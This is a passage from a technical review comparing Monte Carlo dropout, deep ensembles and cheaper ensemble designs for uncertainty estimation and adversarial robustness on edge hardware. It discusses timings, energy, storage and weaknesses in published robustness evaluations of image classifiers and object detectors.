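On the slow processor, arithmetic takes nearly all the time, and the ensemble is six times faster than dropout. On the accelerator, the ensemble spends most of its time loading weights, and batched dropout is almost twice as fast. Dropout run one pass at a time is the slowest option on the accelerator and also fetches the most data, so it will usually use the most energy.

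Batching needs working memory for the intermediate results. One layer's output of 64 feature maps, each 32 by 32 values, takes 64 KB at 8 bits per value, so a batch of 30 takes about 2 MB. That is a small fraction of a phone's memory but more than many microcontrollers have.

Timings in Klein's thesis show how much time batching can save on small Arm processors. One version of LeNet-5 has ten output layers on a shared body and needs only 2.7% more arithmetic than the plain network. On a Cortex-A72, it processed one image in 0.51 milliseconds and a batch of 32 in 2.71 milliseconds. On the newer Cortex-A76, the times were 0.27 and 0.63 milliseconds.

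If dropout passes batched equally well, 32 dropout passes would take about as long on the A72 as five ensemble members run one after another (2.55 milliseconds), and less than half as long on the A76 (0.63 milliseconds against 1.35). This is only an estimate, because Klein did not time dropout. Masks would add some work, and a larger network may keep the processor busy with a single image, so batching would save less time.

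### Masks, compilers and in-memory chips

Ordinary dropout makes a separate random choice for every value in a layer. For the layer above, with 65,536 outputs, 30 passes need almost two million random choices. Spatial dropout switches off whole feature maps instead, so the same layer needs 64 choices per pass and 1,920 in total. The quality of the random number generator also affects security as well as speed. If a device restarts the generator from the same seed each time, an attacker who learns the seed can predict the dropout masks.

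Ahmed and colleagues point out that dropout circuits take up area and add delay on a specialised chip. In *Scalable and Efficient Uncertainty Estimation and Reduction in Edge-AI Accelerators*, Ahmed (2024) adds that the number of random-number generators and dropout circuits can grow with the size of the model.

Software can be a bigger obstacle to Monte Carlo dropout. Tools that prepare a trained network for a device usually delete its dropout layers, because ordinary prediction doesn't use them. Every pass on the same input then gives the same answer, so the measured uncertainty is always zero. A developer can get round this by supplying the dropout masks as an extra input and multiplying the activations by them, if the accelerator supports the multiplication at that point in the network.

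Ensemble members are ordinary networks, so they need no such workaround and benefit fully from existing compilers. Klein used TVM, a compiler that generates code for a particular processor, and let it search for the fastest way to run each operation. The next table gives running times for a batch of 128 digits with LeNet-5.

| Processor | One network, untuned | One network, tuned | Ten members, untuned | Ten members, tuned |
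|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-A72 | 59.43 ms | 8.17 ms | 594.31 ms | 81.69 ms |
| Cortex-A76 | 26.50 ms | 2.55 ms | 265.04 ms | 25.49 ms |

On the A76, ten tuned members took slightly less time than one untuned network. Comparing a well-compiled ensemble with a dropout model that the compiler handles badly would therefore measure the software more than the methods. The ensemble's times are also almost exactly ten times a single member's, so they include almost no time for switching between members. A device that has to load each member from slow storage would take longer.

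Some experimental chips do the arithmetic inside the memory that holds the weights, so they don't have to fetch them. Ahmed and colleagues note that batching is difficult on such chips when they are built from memristors, which store each weight as an electrical resistance. Without batching, dropout passes have to run one after another. A deep ensemble needs a separate memory array for each member, unless the chip rewrites its weights between members.

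Klein describes an optical prototype whose weights can't be rewritten fast enough for random sampling, so its designers put the randomness in the signals that pass through the weights. The randomness comes from natural fluctuations in the light, so the device doesn't have to compute it. The prototype doesn't use dropout, but it shows that noise in the signals can suit such hardware better than several sets of weights.

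### Running only the last layers many times

A developer can make MC dropout much cheaper by using dropout only in the later layers. The early layers then give the same output on every pass, so the device can run them once, store the result and repeat only the rest. If a share s of the computation comes before the first dropout layer, T passes cost

s + T(1 − s)

ordinary passes. With s = 0.95 and T = 30, that is 0.95 + 30 × 0.05 = 2.45, about half the computation of five ensemble members. The saving falls quickly as dropout moves earlier. At s = 0.5, the same 30 passes cost 15.5. They cost less than five members only if s exceeds 25/29, or about 86%, and 100 passes need about 96%.

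Rock, Azevedo and colleagues (2021), in *On Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Resource-Constrained Mobile Applications*, timed this shortcut on the four-core Arm Cortex-A57 processor of a Jetson Nano, a small computer board. They used ENet, a network designed for speed, to outline people in 640-by-640-pixel images. Each method used three passes or members. The Dice score measures how well the outline overlaps the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. A lower calibration error is better.

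| Method | Time per image | Dice score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.9 s | 0.791 | 0.035 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.7 s | 0.889 | 0.007 |
| MC dropout, three full passes | 2.8 s | 0.855 | 0.013 |
| MC dropout, early layers run once | 1.4 s | 0.855 | 0.013 |

With equal passes, dropout saved no time over the ensemble unless it used the shortcut of storing the early result. It then took about half as long as the ensemble, and its predictions were unchanged because the shortcut does not alter the calculation. The ensemble still gave better outlines and better calibration. Rock and colleagues report no energy figures, but if the board drew a constant 5 watts, the ensemble would use 13.5 joules per image and dropout with the shortcut would use 7 joules.

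Three passes are few for dropout. If the shortcut explains the whole saving, s was about 0.72 here, and 30 passes would take about eight seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for five ensemble members. But Rock and colleagues also ran the three repeated parts as a batch, which may have saved time too. In that case s was lower, and 30 passes could take more or less than eight seconds, depending on how efficiently a larger batch runs.

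Spatial dropout can reduce computation further because it removes whole feature maps, so the next layer can skip the arithmetic for them. With ordinary dropout, the processor typically multiplies by the zeros anyway. In preliminary tests, a dropout rate of 75% made the computation up to 3.8 times faster, close to the factor of four expected from removing three-quarters of the inputs.

Such high rates require a larger network to stay accurate, which can cancel the saving in storage. In a separate test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Rock and colleagues found that dropout matched or beat an ensemble of three, using a rate of 10% in training and 30% at test time. But their dropout network had three times as many channels per layer as each ensemble member. The number of weights in a convolutional layer grows with the product of its input and output channels, so most layers had nine times as many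 weights as the same layers in a single member. The dropout model would need about three times the storage of the whole ensemble.

Ahmed and colleagues object that repeating the last layers takes a lot of memory, because those layers tend to be the largest. In a ResNet-32, the last two convolutional layers and the classifier hold about 75% of the weights. This objection applies when each branch has its own weights, but in the version that Rock and colleagues propose, all the branches share one set and differ only in their masks. Ahmed and colleagues also object, correctly, that the shortcut is useless for a network with dropout throughout.

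### What the shortcut gives an attacker

The early layers have no randomness, so an attacker can compute their gradient exactly, without averaging over dropout masks, and search for a perturbation that makes their output resemble that of an image from another class. Every dropout pass then starts from the same misleading values, and the passes will probably produce the same wrong label.

Shared early layers can also make the sub-networks' gradients more alike. Suppose the early layers output two features, each controlled by one pixel, and the first is ten times as sensitive to its pixel as the second. Suppose two dropout masks leave later layers whose gradients with respect to these features are perpendicular, (1, 1) and (1, −1). The attacker changes pixels, though, and the gradients with respect to the pixels are (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine is 0.98. In the earlier linear illustration,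 averaging two members increases the perturbation the attacker needs by 41% if their gradients are perpendicular, but by only 0.5% if the cosine is 0.98.

Applying dropout only in the last layers may not make the network much worse at classifying adversarial examples correctly, because Feng and colleagues found that dropout gave ordinarily trained networks no benefit there. It could do more harm to detection, which would then rely only on disagreement that arises in the last layers.

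Maganti's network is an extreme case, with dropout only just before the final layer. Nearly all its computation could be done once and reused for every pass, although the paper reruns the full network each time. Maganti explains that if such a network gives a pixel a probability of about 0.05, the predictions from thirty passes might range only from 0.03 to 0.08. These are all on the same side of the decision boundary, so the measured disagreement is small even if the label is wrong. Neither Maganti nor Rock and colleagues tested the models with adversarial examples, so the size of the loss under attack is unknown.

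### Stochastic-Shield

*Stochastic-Shield* (Oendro, de Jong and Maji, 2021) proposed MC dropout as a defence for small devices. It used networks with 8-bit weights and activations, which take a quarter of the storage of the usual 32-bit versions. In their tests, the 8-bit networks were as easy to fool with FGSM and PGD as the 32-bit ones.

Their defence works as follows:

1. Round the image's colours to 5 bits, leaving 32 levels per channel instead of 256.
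2. Replace each value with the median of a 2-by-2 block of neighbours, which removes isolated changes.
3. Run the filtered image through the network five times with dropout on, and average the outputs.

Monte Carlo dropout needs no new training if the network already has dropout layers. The filter runs once per image, so nearly all the extra computation comes from the five forward passes.

The filter works only against small perturbations because it rounds brightness to 32 levels, each covering about eight steps. A change of two steps moves a typical value into the next level only about a quarter of the time, so the filter removes most of the perturbation. A change of eight steps almost always gets through. Oendro and colleagues likewise found that the filter helped at low perturbation budgets, dropout did better at high ones, and the combination did best, with up to three times the accuracy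 of the undefended network.

The attacks were FGSM and ten-step PGD, with L∞ budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps, and an untargeted L2 Carlini-Wagner attack with 1,000 steps in each of nine search rounds. The table gives accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack. VGG16 and MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, classified CIFAR-10 images. The small convolutional network classified house numbers.

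| Network | No defence | Filter only | Dropout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 51.9% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 54.1% |
| VGG16 | 66.7% | 65.7% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Small convolutional network | 69.7% | 80.8% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The first column shows that the attack largely failed. With no fixed perturbation budget, it should fool almost any undefended network, but the undefended networks here kept 51.9% to 69.7% accuracy. Oendro and colleagues call the attack not very strong and note that PGD at the largest budget left less than 10% accuracy. The defence's gains of 2.2 to 13.9 points are therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against a working attack.

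PGD was stronger, but ten steps are too few for a reliable test, and Oendro and colleagues don't describe averaging gradients over masks. The rounding step also hinders the attacker because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, as its output changes only when a value crosses into the next level. An adaptive attacker would apply the rounding when measuring the loss and ignore it when computing the gradient, much as Dhillon and Carlini did with the random pruning in SAP. Until someone runs that attack with enough steps and masks, the reported robustness is only a loose upper limit.

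Oendro and colleagues chose five passes to limit the extra work. They suggest that running the passes as a batch would keep the added delay small, but they report no times or energy use. Running the layers before the first dropout layer only once would hardly help their VGG16, because its first dropout layer comes straight after the first convolution. MobileNetV2 would benefit more, because its first dropout layer comes after ten of its main blocks.

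Rock and colleagues and Klein, by contrast, measured speed on Arm processors but didn't attack the models they timed. A developer can't take robustness from one paper and speed from another, because the number of passes, the position of the dropout layers and the numerical precision affect both. To get usable figures, a developer would need to run an adaptive attack on the exact compiled model and measure that model's time and energy per image on the same device.

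## Can a cheaper design keep the benefit of independent members?

Some designs match a deep ensemble's accuracy on ordinary images while storing much less, but they are far less certain to match its robustness. The two that most resemble MC dropout were tested without an attacker, and several of those built for defence were tested only against weak attacks. The best-tested design prunes one adversarially trained network in several ways. It has roughly the same robust accuracy as that network, with a fifth of the weights.

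### Fixed masks with a chosen overlap

Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020), in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, blame MC dropout's similar predictions on its ever-changing masks. Every unit has to work alongside every other unit at some point in training, which pushes all the sub-networks towards the same answer. Their method draws a few masks before training and never changes them. Three numbers define the masks: how many there are (N), how many units each one keeps (M), and a scale S that controls the overlap. The masks are made as follows:

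1. Write N lists of M × S zeros.
2. In each list, change M zeros, chosen at random, to ones.
3. Delete any position that is zero in every list.

In each mask, a one keeps a unit and a zero switches it off. In a convolutional network, each mask position can control a whole feature map. Each training example uses one randomly chosen mask, and each prediction averages N passes, one per mask.

The overlap between two masks is the number of units that both keep, divided by the number that at least one keeps. Each mask keeps a fraction 1/S of the positions, so two masks have about 1/S² in common and together cover about 2/S − 1/S². This makes the overlap about 1/(2S − 1), which is 100% at S = 1 and 20% at S = 3. With a very large S, the masks hardly overlap and the members behave like separate networks. With a very large N, training hardly ever repeats a mask, and the method becomes MC dropout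 with rate 1 − 1/S.

To lower the overlap between members, a developer can either widen the layers or keep the network's size fixed and give each member fewer units. Durasov and colleagues widened the network for CIFAR-10 and kept its size fixed for ImageNet. All the averaged models in the table use four passes or members.

| | One network | MC dropout | Masksembles | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
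| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 89% | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 size | 1× | 1× | 2.3× | 4× |
| CIFAR-10 training time | 10 min | 12 min | 16 min | 40 min |
| ImageNet accuracy | 71% | 69% | 70–72% | 74% |
| ImageNet size | 1× | 1× | 1× | 4× |
| ImageNet training time | 50 h | 80 h | 55–70 h | 200 h |

On CIFAR-10, the method matched the ensemble using slightly more than half the storage. On ImageNet, where it had no extra weights, it scored at least two points lower than the ensemble, although its calibration was about as good.

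Durasov and colleagues also tested the models on images with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. On CIFAR-10, Masksembles again performed about as well as the ensemble and better than dropout. But these corruptions weren't designed to fool a particular model, and the paper includes no adversarial attack. Because Masksembles uses fixed masks, an attacker could compute its exact gradient.

### Sub-networks with no weights in common

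Masksembles members still share the weights that connect the units they both keep. The method in *Ex uno plures*, called orthogonal dropout, removes this sharing by dividing one network's weights among five members:

1. Train a network using all the weights that no member owns yet.
2. Give each of these weights a score, starting from its size, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to find a good fifth of the original network.
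3. Train that fifth further on its own. It becomes a member.
4. Set its weights aside and repeat with the rest.

Each member also has its own batch-normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network. All five share a final layer that stays at its random starting values. The table gives accuracy on clean images.

| Data and network | One network | MC dropout, 30 passes | Masksembles | Orthogonal dropout | Deep ensemble of five |
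|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 73.0% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 56.3% | 56.3% | 50.1% | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 79.8% | 79.6% | 76.7% | 82.8% | 82.7% |

Orthogonal dropout's lead over the deep ensemble on CIFAR-100 comes mainly from its frozen final layer. When the ensemble's members also had a frozen final layer, their accuracy rose to 77.8%. The two methods are therefore about equal, which is still a good result for orthogonal dropout because it needs only a fifth of the storage.

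The paper also measured whether members tend to be right and wrong on the same images, using a score that is lower when members are more diverse. On CIFAR-100, MC dropout scored 0.776, the deep ensemble 0.652, and non-overlapping masks chosen at random 0.655. Separate weights and separate training were therefore enough to nearly match the ensemble's diversity in predictions, which supports the view that dropout sub-networks are alike because they share weights and training.

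The saving is almost entirely in storage. The device must record which member each weight belongs to, which takes up to three bits per weight for five members. For a network with 11 million 8-bit weights, this raises storage from 11 MB to about 15 MB, compared with 55 MB for a full ensemble. Prediction takes five passes. The masks remove scattered individual weights, so an ordinary processor will usually still multiply by the zeros and save no time. Training takes longer than for a deep ensemble, with up to 420 epochs (passes through the training data) per member instead of 200.

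*Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (Whitaker, 2023) describes a way to train such members with less computation. In one experiment, Whitaker trained a parent network for 140 epochs, then split it into six smaller networks and trained each for ten more, for a total of 200 epochs. But the smaller networks all start from the same trained solution, and Whitaker warns that sharing learned weights tends to make members more alike.

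*Ex uno plures* reports no results under attack either. The members of its ensemble could make different mistakes on clean images and still have similar gradients. Each member also has only a fifth of the weights, and in the pruning results below, robust accuracy tends to fall as a network loses weights.

### Random mixtures of two networks

Random layer sampling, the defence in *Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack*, stores two networks of the same design and builds each ensemble member by taking every layer at random from one or the other. With 50 layers, this gives 2⁵⁰ possible members, or about a million billion. Each training step trains three random members together, and each prediction averages the outputs of ten. The defence therefore needs twice the storage of one network and ten times the computation per prediction.

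Any two combinations have about half their layers in common, so a perturbation that fools one has a good chance of fooling another. An attack can therefore work even if, as the paper argues, the attacker will almost never meet the same combination twice.

The defence beat a plain ensemble when the attacker used a single model in each case. On CIFAR-10, with a PGD budget of 0.01, its accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 55.2% for five separate ResNet-50s. Attacking 15 combinations together weakened the defence against PGD, as described earlier, and lowered its accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 91.7% to 81.7%. Doubling the PGD budget lowered its accuracy from 70.9% to 39.2% even when the attacker used only one combination.

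These figures are probably still too high. PGD used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, which is the same setting that had made ADP look robust. The paper says that the defence works by hiding the gradient, but it does not report an EOT attack that uses new combinations at each step.

### Coordinated dropout during training

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Ensemble Robustness by Adaptive Sampling in Dropout-Based Simultaneous Training*, use dropout to make three full-size networks differ. Their method builds on Huang and colleagues' form of dropout, described earlier. Each network has a preferred response strength for the units in its last hidden layer, and training keeps a unit with probability

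p = 0.127 + 0.85 · exp(−2z)

where z grows with the squared distance between the unit's strength and the preferred one. A unit at the preferred strength stays about 98% of the time, and one far from it about 13% of the time. The earlier method used a sharp cut-off instead of this smooth curve, and added a slow penalty on similar gradients.

Dropping that penalty saves training time. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 80 seconds, compared with 54 for a plain ensemble, 703 for the earlier penalty and 4,106 for *TRS*. It saves no memory or computation at prediction time, because the device still stores and runs three complete networks.

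The paper also gives an estimate of the cosine r between the gradients of independently trained networks, which the comparisons of predictions could not provide. For three plain ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, the three pairwise cosines had a median sum of 0.606, or about 0.2 per pair. In the linear illustration with r = 0.2, five members withstand a perturbation 1.67 times as large as one member does, and adding more members cannot raise this above 2.24 times. Such a small gain is consistent with the collapse of plain ensembles under long attacks. The paper measures the gradients only at the original images, and they may be better aligned a short distance away.

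In the reported results, the new method was much more robust than a plain ensemble. Under PGD with a budget of 0.02, its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 45.90%, compared with 7.49% for the plain ensemble. At 0.04, the figures were 27.50% and 0.37%.

But the paper's gradient measurements cast doubt on these results. The members' gradients had a median total length of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, about two million times smaller than the plain ensemble's. Wu, Huang and colleagues interpret the small gradients as smoothness. However, overconfident networks also have vanishing gradients, which can make PGD fail.

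The reported cosines also suggest this. Their median sum was about 10⁻¹¹, whereas two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Software usually sets a minimum for the lengths it divides by when computing a cosine, so near-zero gradients can produce a near-zero cosine whatever their directions. A test with AutoAttack, whose DLR loss is designed for such networks, would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

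The gains were more believable when the new dropout was combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 with a PGD budget of 0.02, adversarial training scored 44.11% alone and 53.11% with the new dropout. The same doubt about gradients applies, since the paper measured gradients only without adversarial training.

### Running one member at random

A randomised ensemble stores several networks but runs only one, chosen at random for each input. Prediction then takes a single pass, although the device still has to store every member and the developer has to train them all. MC dropout with one pass is a randomised ensemble whose members share their weights.

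The attacker's best perturbation is the one that fools the largest share of the members. Suppose there are two, each chosen half the time. If every perturbation that fools one fools the other, the pair's robust accuracy is just that of a single member. If no perturbation ever fools both, the attacker succeeds at most half the time on any image. For two members with robust accuracies a and b, where b is the lower, the pair's robust accuracy must lie between

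(a + b)/2 and (1 + b)/2

| Members' robust accuracies | Lowest for the pair | Highest for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 45% | 45% | 72.5% |
| 45% and 0% | 22.5% | 50% |
| 60% and 0% | 30% | 50% |

The pair in the last row can never be as good as its stronger member alone. A weak second network is worth adding only if b is above 2a − 1 and the two networks have very different weaknesses. The upper limits also assume that the attacker gets one try. In the best case of the first row, the same 55% of images each fool one of the two members. An attacker who can resubmit an image ten times will almost always reach the member it fools, so the robust accuracy falls from 72.5% to about 45%.

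Standard PGD can miss these weaknesses. If two linear members have equal and opposite gradients, the average gradient is zero, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in. The attacker could still succeed half the time by attacking only one member.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that PGD overestimates the robustness of randomised ensembles, even when it is adapted to the random choice of member. Their ARC attack succeeds where PGD fails, and under it the randomised ensembles they tested were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network. Their 2023 paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, derives theoretical limits for such ensembles and the conditions under which they are useful, and proposes a way to train better ones.

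### Pruning one robust network in several ways

Efficient Ensemble Defense (EED), which Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, propose, starts from a single adversarially trained network. Pruning means permanently removing the weights that seem least important, and different ways of scoring importance remove different weights. EED works as follows:

1. Prune the network with four scoring methods, three times each. Every run uses a quarter of the training data that all runs share and another quarter of its own. This gives 12 small networks.
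2. For each possible combination of them, compute a diversity score of 1 − p₂/p₁. Here p₁ is the chance that an attack fools one randomly chosen member, and p₂ is the chance that it fools both of two.
3. Choose the smallest combination with a high score.
4. Train its members together, with extra terms in the loss for diversity, for avoiding confident mistakes and for keeping most weights at zero.

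In the main experiment, pruning removed about 95% of the weights from each small network, so roughly four networks fit into 20% of the original size. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. HARP, which prunes a robust network once, had the best AutoAttack score among the other pruning methods.

| | Original network | HARP | EED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 11.2 million | 2.2 million | 2.2 million |
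| Clean accuracy | 87.05% | 83.84% | 86.13% |
| PGD | 56.14% | 52.56% | 55.71% |
| AutoAttack | 48.02% | 45.36% | 48.13% |
| Speed | 1.00× | 1.81× | 1.86× |

The maximum speed-up of 1.86 times is relative to one unpruned network, which is more impressive than the same speed-up over a five-member ensemble would be. But Jung and Song measured it on a large graphics processor, and the speed-up may be larger or smaller on a phone or microcontroller.

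EED mostly preserves robustness that the original network already had. On VGG16, it scored 47.49% under AutoAttack and the original scored 48.52%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 90% of the weights removed, EED scored 26.89% and the original 28.79%. Heavier pruning reduces EED's advantage over single networks. With 95% of the ResNet-18's weights removed, it scored 45.69% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 46.10% of one of the methods it was compared with.

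The different scoring methods don't seem to provide enough diversity by themselves. When all the small networks trained on the same data, AutoAttack accuracy fell to 45.74%, close to HARP's score. That test also had fewer networks to choose from, which may account for part of the drop.

### Does early stopping create a new target?

EED saves further time by running its members one after another and stopping when the prediction seems reliable. After each member, it checks how much the average prediction has changed and how confident that prediction is. Stopping early raises the speed from 1.27× to 1.64× at 50% pruning, but only from 1.80× to 1.86× at 80% pruning.

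Anyone who knows the rule can attack it in two ways. The first is to make the system stop too soon. Suppose four members classify an image into two classes, and a perturbation makes the first two give the wrong class a probability of 0.95 while the others give it 0.02. The average over all four is 0.485, so the full ensemble classifies the image correctly. But the second member leaves the average at 0.95, so the system may stop there and return the wrong label. The attacker has to fool only the members that run first, each of which is much smaller than the original network.

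The second is to keep the members undecided so that the system never stops early. For EED at 50% pruning, each prediction would then take about 29% longer. The label could still be right, but a device that relies on the average running time might miss its deadline or drain its battery.

Jung and Song report no attack aimed at the stopping rule, and the rule may have interfered with the attacks they did run. At 50% pruning, switching on early stopping raised AutoAttack accuracy from 50.76% to 52.35%, although fewer members ran. They suggest this is because members in a larger ensemble conflict with each other. The gradient attacks may also have been unable to account for a decision that changes abruptly when another member runs. Repeating the attack on the full ensemble, then testing those images with early stopping on, would help distinguish these explanations.

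*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a driving system, where it switches the whole ensemble on and off. It defends detectors that find objects such as stop signs in a camera's images. The attacker sticks a printed patch on the sign or projects a pattern onto it, and can change the pixels in that part of the scene by any amount but cannot alter the rest.

The members come from a hypernetwork, a network that turns random noise into weights for another network. Generating all the weights of YOLO-small, a fast detector, would take a hypernetwork with 635 million weights. AdROD's hypernetwork needs only about 10 million because it generates small corrections to the existing detector, each the product of two thin matrices. It can therefore create new members for every frame. Corrections to one base detector may leave its weaknesses in place. Wu, Guo and colleagues found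 that varying the weights alone wasn't enough against patches, so they also transform the input image differently for each member.

Running ten members all the time is slow. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer for vehicles and robots, YOLO-small processed 66.9 frames per second and an ensemble of ten processed 5.4. At the lower rate, a car going 50 km/h travels about 2.6 metres between frames. AdROD's on-demand mode runs the ordinary detector with a simple object tracker and starts the ensemble only when an object abruptly disappears. If the ensemble ran on 5% of frames, the average speed would be about 43 frames per second.

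This trigger has the same two weak points as EED's stopping rule. An object can disappear only after it has been detected, so a patch that hides a sign from the moment it comes into view might never start the ensemble. An attacker could also make objects flicker in and out of view to force the slow mode. Wu, Guo and colleagues report that AdROD outperformed five other defences. Their strongest attacker knows the full design but not the random noise in use during the attack, which is a fair assumption for a moving car if the attacker can't predict the noise.

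### Would one larger network do better?

EED's comparison with HARP is the closest test of whether to divide a fixed number of weights among several networks or put them all in one. EED's small networks, with 2.2 million weights in total, scored 2.8 points higher under AutoAttack than HARP's single pruned network of the same size. But EED's final training used extra terms in the loss, and without the two that Jung and Song tested separately, its score fell to 28.94%. HARP didn't have the same final training, so the difference can't all be due to averaging.

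EED scored 52.35% under AutoAttack at half the original size, compared with 48.02% for the full network. That would be good evidence for splitting the weights, but the results need checking. The paper gives two different PGD scores for this model, 57.83% and 56.09%. Its house-number scores are also identical at 50% and 80% pruning under every attack, which suggests a copying error.

Better training of a single network can achieve as much. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, raised the full ResNet-18's AutoAttack score from 48.02% to 51.48%. Pruning that network into an ensemble with EED raised the score only another 0.05 percentage points, to 51.53%.

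For full-size networks, Grefenstette and colleagues found that widening one adversarially trained network was about as good as averaging two trained separately. A developer with spare storage could therefore start with a bigger network, which has no stopping rule to attack and no random choice to complicate testing. If storage is limited, the fair comparison is between EED and a single small network given the same total training, including the training spent on the 12 candidates. Jung and Song don't report that comparison, and they name the amount of training EED needs as one of its main limitations.
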